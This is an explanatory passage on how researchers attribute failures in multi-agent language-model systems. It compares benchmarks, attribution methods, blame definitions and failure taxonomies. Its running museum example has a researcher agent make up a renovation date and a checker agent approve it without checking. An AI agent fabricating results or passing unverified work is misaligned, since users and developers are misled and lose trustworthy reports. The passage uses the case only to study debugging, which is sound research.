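The benchmark came with three procedures for getting a language model to find the decisive step. In the all-at-once procedure, the model reads the whole trace and names an agent and a step. In the step-by-step procedure, it reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it considers decisive. In binary search, it chooses the half of the trace it thinks contains the error, then repeats this with the chosen half until one step remains. A trace of 64 steps needs only six choices, but one wrong choice discards the right step. If each choice had an independent 80 per cent chance of being right, the search would end at the right step only 26 per cent of the time (0.8⁶).

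Liao and colleagues compare the three procedures with random guessing, using published results and their own tests with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

| Procedure | Magentic-One: agent | Magentic-One: step | CaptainAgent: agent | CaptainAgent: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| All at once | 48.3% | 5.2% | 59.5% | 15.9% |
| Step by step | 34.3% | 6.9% | 28.3% | 17.8% |
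| Binary search | 36.2% | 6.9% | 30.1% | 16.6% |

On the CaptainAgent runs, which are shorter, all three procedures found the right step less often than guessing would. Naming the right agent is easier than finding the right step because a team has only a few agents, and each may take many steps.

### Two ways to choose the step to blame

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, use a different definition in their benchmark, TraceElephant, which they released in April. They blame the earliest step after which failure is inevitable:

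t* = min{t : every possible continuation after step t fails}

Suppose a user asks how many years passed between a museum's opening and its first renovation. A researcher agent cannot find the renovation date and makes one up. A checker agent, instructed to compare every date with a source, approves it. A writer agent then subtracts one date from the other.

| Step | What happens | Would correcting this step rescue the run? | Can the run still succeed afterwards? |
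|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | The researcher invents a date | Yes | Yes, if the checker does its job |
| 5 | The checker approves the date | Yes | No |
| 6 | The writer subtracts the dates | No, the subtraction is already right | No |

Under Who&When's definition, the decisive mistake is at the first "yes" in the third column, so it is the researcher's, while under TraceElephant's it is at the first "no" in the last column, so it is the checker's.

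A fault tree would join the two mistakes with an AND gate, since the wrong answer required both. If the researcher invented a date in 10 per cent of runs and the checker missed 30 per cent of invented dates, 3 per cent of runs would fail this way, and halving either figure would halve that rate. A developer therefore cannot tell from either label which repair is better, because that depends on how much work each takes and what other failures it would prevent. A better checker, for example, might also catch other agents' mistakes.

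TraceElephant's formula is hard to apply literally. A language model's output varies, so the writer might happen to look up the renovation date again and correct it. If such chance corrections count as possible continuations, hardly any failure is inevitable before the final answer, and the last step would nearly always get the blame. Chen and colleagues avoid this by treating a mistake as recoverable as long as a later component has the explicit task of catching it, and they blame the component that misses that chance. The label then depends on the agents' assigned tasks. If nobody had told the checker to verify dates, the blame would move back to the researcher, even though neither agent had behaved differently.

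### Seeing what each agent saw

TraceElephant contains 220 failures from 380 runs. Besides the two systems in Who&When, it covers SWE-Agent, a single agent that repairs software and whose planning and tool-use parts count as separate components. Three people experienced in debugging such systems labelled the failures. Before they discussed their differences, their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is no more than chance, was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. Chen and colleagues divided the runs among the annotators but don't report how many runs more than one person labelled, so it is hard to judge how much data these scores are based on. If the scores are accurate, a program that always matched one expert would still disagree with another fairly often.

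Who&When recorded only what each agent produced. TraceElephant also records what each agent received, including its prompt, the earlier messages it could see and the results from its tools. In the museum example, suppose the researcher had found the right date, but the software that assembles the prompts cut it off before it reached the writer. The writer would seem to have ignored the date if developers saw only the outputs. Chen and colleagues estimate that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21 per cent of Who&When's failures from outputs alone.

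They tested this by removing information from the traces. GPT-4o, which could look up individual steps and knew the correct answer to each task, produced these results:

| Information available | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs and a description of the team and task | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs and inputs | 57% | 23% |
| Full trace | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Full trace and re-running | 66.7% | 33.3% |

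Full traces raised step accuracy from 17 to 30 per cent, which is the relative gain of up to 76 per cent reported in the paper's abstract. When GPT-4o had the full trace but not the correct answer to the task, it found the right agent 59.1 per cent of the time and the right step 26.1 per cent of the time.

Re-running the system added only three points for steps and less than one for agents. The method proposes up to three suspect steps. For each, it replays the run up to that step, changes the input to steer the agent away from the suspected mistake, and checks the next three steps. This can show whether the agent's immediate behaviour improves, but not whether the whole task would have succeeded, which both definitions depend on. Chen and colleagues stop after three steps because longer runs vary for unrelated reasons. They also found that many failures come from the system's design, so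 a run may still fail after a good correction.

Late mistakes were much easier to find than early ones. In Magentic-One, step accuracy was 52 per cent for late errors, 19 per cent for middle ones and 8 per cent for early ones. But decisive errors in that system were concentrated in the early steps, when the orchestrator plans and assigns the work. A bad plan may look reasonable until another agent tries to carry it out.

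### Following an error through a run

Error-propagation modelling, which Liao and colleagues published in October 2026, tries to separate the step that introduced an error from later steps that only passed it on. A language model does most of the work, in five stages:

1. It works out from the question what a correct answer would need, then finds the step where the failure became visible. In the museum example, this is the writer's answer.
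2. It divides the trace into subtasks and records which steps used information from which others.
3. It follows these links backwards from the wrong answer to the checker and the researcher. It then goes forwards again, marking where an error appeared, spread, changed or was corrected. Separately, it looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without making progress.
4. It selects at most two suspects from the chain of information and two from the loops.
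5. It judges whether a small repair to each suspect step would have saved the run, and names one agent and step.

The last stage is a thought experiment, since the method does not re-run the team. With GPT-4o, the method found the right step in 32.8 per cent of the Magentic-One runs and 50.0 per cent of the CaptainAgent runs, compared with previous bests of 29.3 and 45.6 per cent. These leads are small, at two of the 58 Magentic-One runs and five or six of the 126 CaptainAgent runs. The gain over the original three procedures is much larger.

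The search for loops mattered most for CaptainAgent, where removing it cut step accuracy from 50.0 to 33.3 per cent. For Magentic-One, the drop was less than two points. A method that only followed bad information from agent to agent would miss a team stuck in a loop.

The method also includes fixed rules for assigning responsibility, such as when to blame the author of a plan and when to blame the agent that carried it out. Other experts might assign blame differently, so some of the method's success may come from sharing the conventions of the people who labelled Who&When.

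### Results with newer models

Replacing GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, with a newer model does not necessarily improve accuracy. Liao and colleagues tried their method with three newer open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7. Step accuracy was lower than with GPT-4o in every case, at 24.6 to 29.3 per cent on the Magentic-One runs and about 40 per cent on the others. This may be because prompts that suit one model do not always suit another.

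Raj and colleagues tested stronger models in September 2026. On the CaptainAgent part of Who&When, GPT-5.5 scored 0.516 in a single pass and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.373. If these scores count correct steps, one pass by GPT-5.5 did about as well as five-stage error-propagation modelling with GPT-4o.

They were mainly interested in much longer records. They suspected that models settle on a plausible culprit early and leave the rest unread. In their method, Continual Search, the model gives an answer, then three more prompts push it to challenge that answer and look for unexamined evidence. The benchmarks below use different measures, so scores are comparable only within a row.

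| Benchmark | Median length in tokens | GPT-5.5: first answer | GPT-5.5: after search | Opus 4.8: first answer | Opus 4.8: after search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MegaRCA-Mix | 286,000 | 0.356 | 0.569 | 0.471 | 0.608 |
| TRAIL | 100,000 | 0.429 | 0.494 | 0.482 | 0.543 |
| TELBench | 39,000 | 0.182 | 0.242 | 0.091 | 0.152 |
| AgentRx | 7,200 | 0.310 | 0.241 | 0.414 | 0.379 |
| Who&When (CaptainAgent) | 2,400 | 0.516 | 0.437 | 0.373 | 0.349 |

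The extra prompts helped on the long records but hurt on the short ones. The model had usually read all of a short record before its first answer, so the prompts only pushed it to change that answer, and it sometimes replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

As a control, Raj and colleagues asked the models to reconsider without telling them to look for new evidence. On MegaRCA-Mix, this raised Opus 4.8's score only to 0.479, which supports their explanation. But it raised GPT-5.5's score to 0.569, as much as the full method did, so unread evidence cannot be the full explanation.

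TELBench comes closest to finding a decisive step in a long record, since models must locate the earliest harmful passage. Even after the extra search, GPT-5.5 found it in only 8 of 33 runs and Opus 4.8 in 5. Choosing a higher-tier model does not reliably help either. On TRAIL, Claude Fable 5 scored 0.498 after the search, while the cheaper Sonnet 5 scored 0.505.

Small models trained to locate failures have done better than large general models on the kind of failures they were trained on. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) reports that its model identified the right agent in 81.0 per cent of cases and the right step in 63.3 per cent on a dataset called TracerTraj, compared with 54.3 and 32.7 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large general model. ASCon had the advantage of training on labelled failures, and the labels in TracerTraj were generated automatically. *AgenTracer*, which introduced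 the dataset, describes replaying runs with changes and deliberately inserting faults.

Inserted faults are useful because researchers know the true cause. The benchmark in *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failures, each made by exactly replaying the start of a successful run and then inserting an error. Because the original run succeeded, there is good reason to blame the error for the failure. But researchers still have to choose a definition of the decisive mistake. For example, if a checker later missed the inserted error, the decisive mistake would be the checker's under TraceElephant's rule.

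### A catalogue of failure types

A developer who knows the decisive step still needs to know what kind of mistake was made there. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which sorts 14 types of failure into three groups. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) matches each group to a place where a check could go.

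| Group | Example of a failure | Where a check could go |
|---|---|---|
| System design | An agent repeats a step that it has already completed | The task and role given to each agent |
| Misalignment between agents | The conversation restarts and loses its progress | The handoffs between agents |
| Task verification | A checker confirms that a chess program compiles but not that it follows the rules of chess | The criteria for calling the task complete |

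The catalogue resembles the list of failure modes in an FMEA, but its entries come from records of real failures. Human annotators agreed closely on how to apply it, scoring 0.88 on a scale similar to TraceElephant's. Agreeing on the kind of failure seems easier than agreeing on the step. A language model then labelled a larger collection of 1,642 traces from seven systems. The agents ran on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, so the frequency of each type has probably changed. Newer agents can still make the same types of mistake.

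Cemri and colleagues also improved some teams' results by redesigning how the agents worked together. This supports the view that a failure can come from how a team is organised as well as from one agent's step.

MAST assumes that agents work in a shared process for a common purpose. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that belong to different owners and keep their own private information. Several of MAST's failure types, such as a conversation restarting, do not occur in that setting, and others have a different meaning. In MAST, withholding information from another agent is a failure. But an agent negotiating a price fails if it reveals the most its owner is willing to pay.

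### When one step takes all the blame

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) questions whether a failed run has one decisive step at all. Three experts read 289 runs and marked every step that they thought had led to failure. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, 16.2 per cent were marked by all three and 56.1 per cent by only one. In the paper's opening example, two analysts blame different steps because one expects the agents to search the web first and the other accepts starting with code.

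The experts had no shared rule for choosing between such views because In and colleagues wanted independent interpretations. Some of the disagreement may therefore be about what counts as a cause, and a definition would reduce that part. But people can agree on how to apply a definition that doesn't suit the repair they have in mind.

In and colleagues propose ranking steps by how many experts marked them. Judged this way, models do much better than chance. On the longer runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44, against 0.13 for a random ranking. They go too far in concluding that earlier poor results came from the benchmarks and not from any lack of ability in the models. A ranking earns partial credit for plausible steps, so it is easier than naming the decisive one, and the low scores on TELBench come from more recent models.

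A ranking keeps candidates for the decisive mistake that a single label would leave out. Combining several models gave In and colleagues better rankings than using one. On TRAIL, by contrast, Raj and colleagues found that a panel of four models scored 0.431, below the 0.482 for Opus 4.8 alone. This may be because the panel chose its answer by vote, which would drop a correct candidate that only one model identified.

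Some failures have no decisive step under Who&When's definition. Suppose another agent had also got the museum's opening date wrong. Correcting either date alone would still leave a wrong answer, so neither mistake would be decisive. In a fault tree, the two mistakes would sit under an OR gate. TraceElephant's definition would still label whichever mistake first got past its last check, but the run would fail again if a developer repaired only that one.

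Neither definition can attribute a failure to a component that does not exist. If the team had no checker, no step in the trace would record its absence, and both definitions would attribute the failure to the researcher. An analyst using STPA would be more likely to notice the missing checker, because the method requires considering missing instructions. In a case like the rental cars on the ferries, where every component worked as designed, there may be no faulty step to find.

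The fault may also lie outside the team of agents. Raj and colleagues therefore let the model attribute a failure to the software around the agent, the environment or the program that grades the answer. In their test on failures caused by faulty benchmarks, Opus 4.8 identified 5 per cent of them in its first answer and 50 per cent after one more prompt, with no false alarms. A method that must always name an agent would have been wrong about all of these failures.

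A further drawback of TraceElephant's rule for safety work is that blame tends to fall on the last safeguard, which in the hospital example would be the physician who relied on an incomplete summary. Who&When's rule has the opposite weakness, since blame would fall on whatever left the fact out of the summary. A developer who read only that label might never ask why the physician's check was so weak.

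A single label is still useful for scoring programs against one another, and it gives a developer somewhere to start. But a developer can record both where an error entered and which safeguards could have stopped it. Jiang and colleagues' formal description of the task already allows several faulty agents, each with several faulty steps, although they tested step accuracy on runs with one label each. For the museum question, the record would list the researcher and the checker. Over hundreds of runs, including successful ones, such records would show what share of invented dates the checker misses, which can't be calculated from a list of first mistakes.
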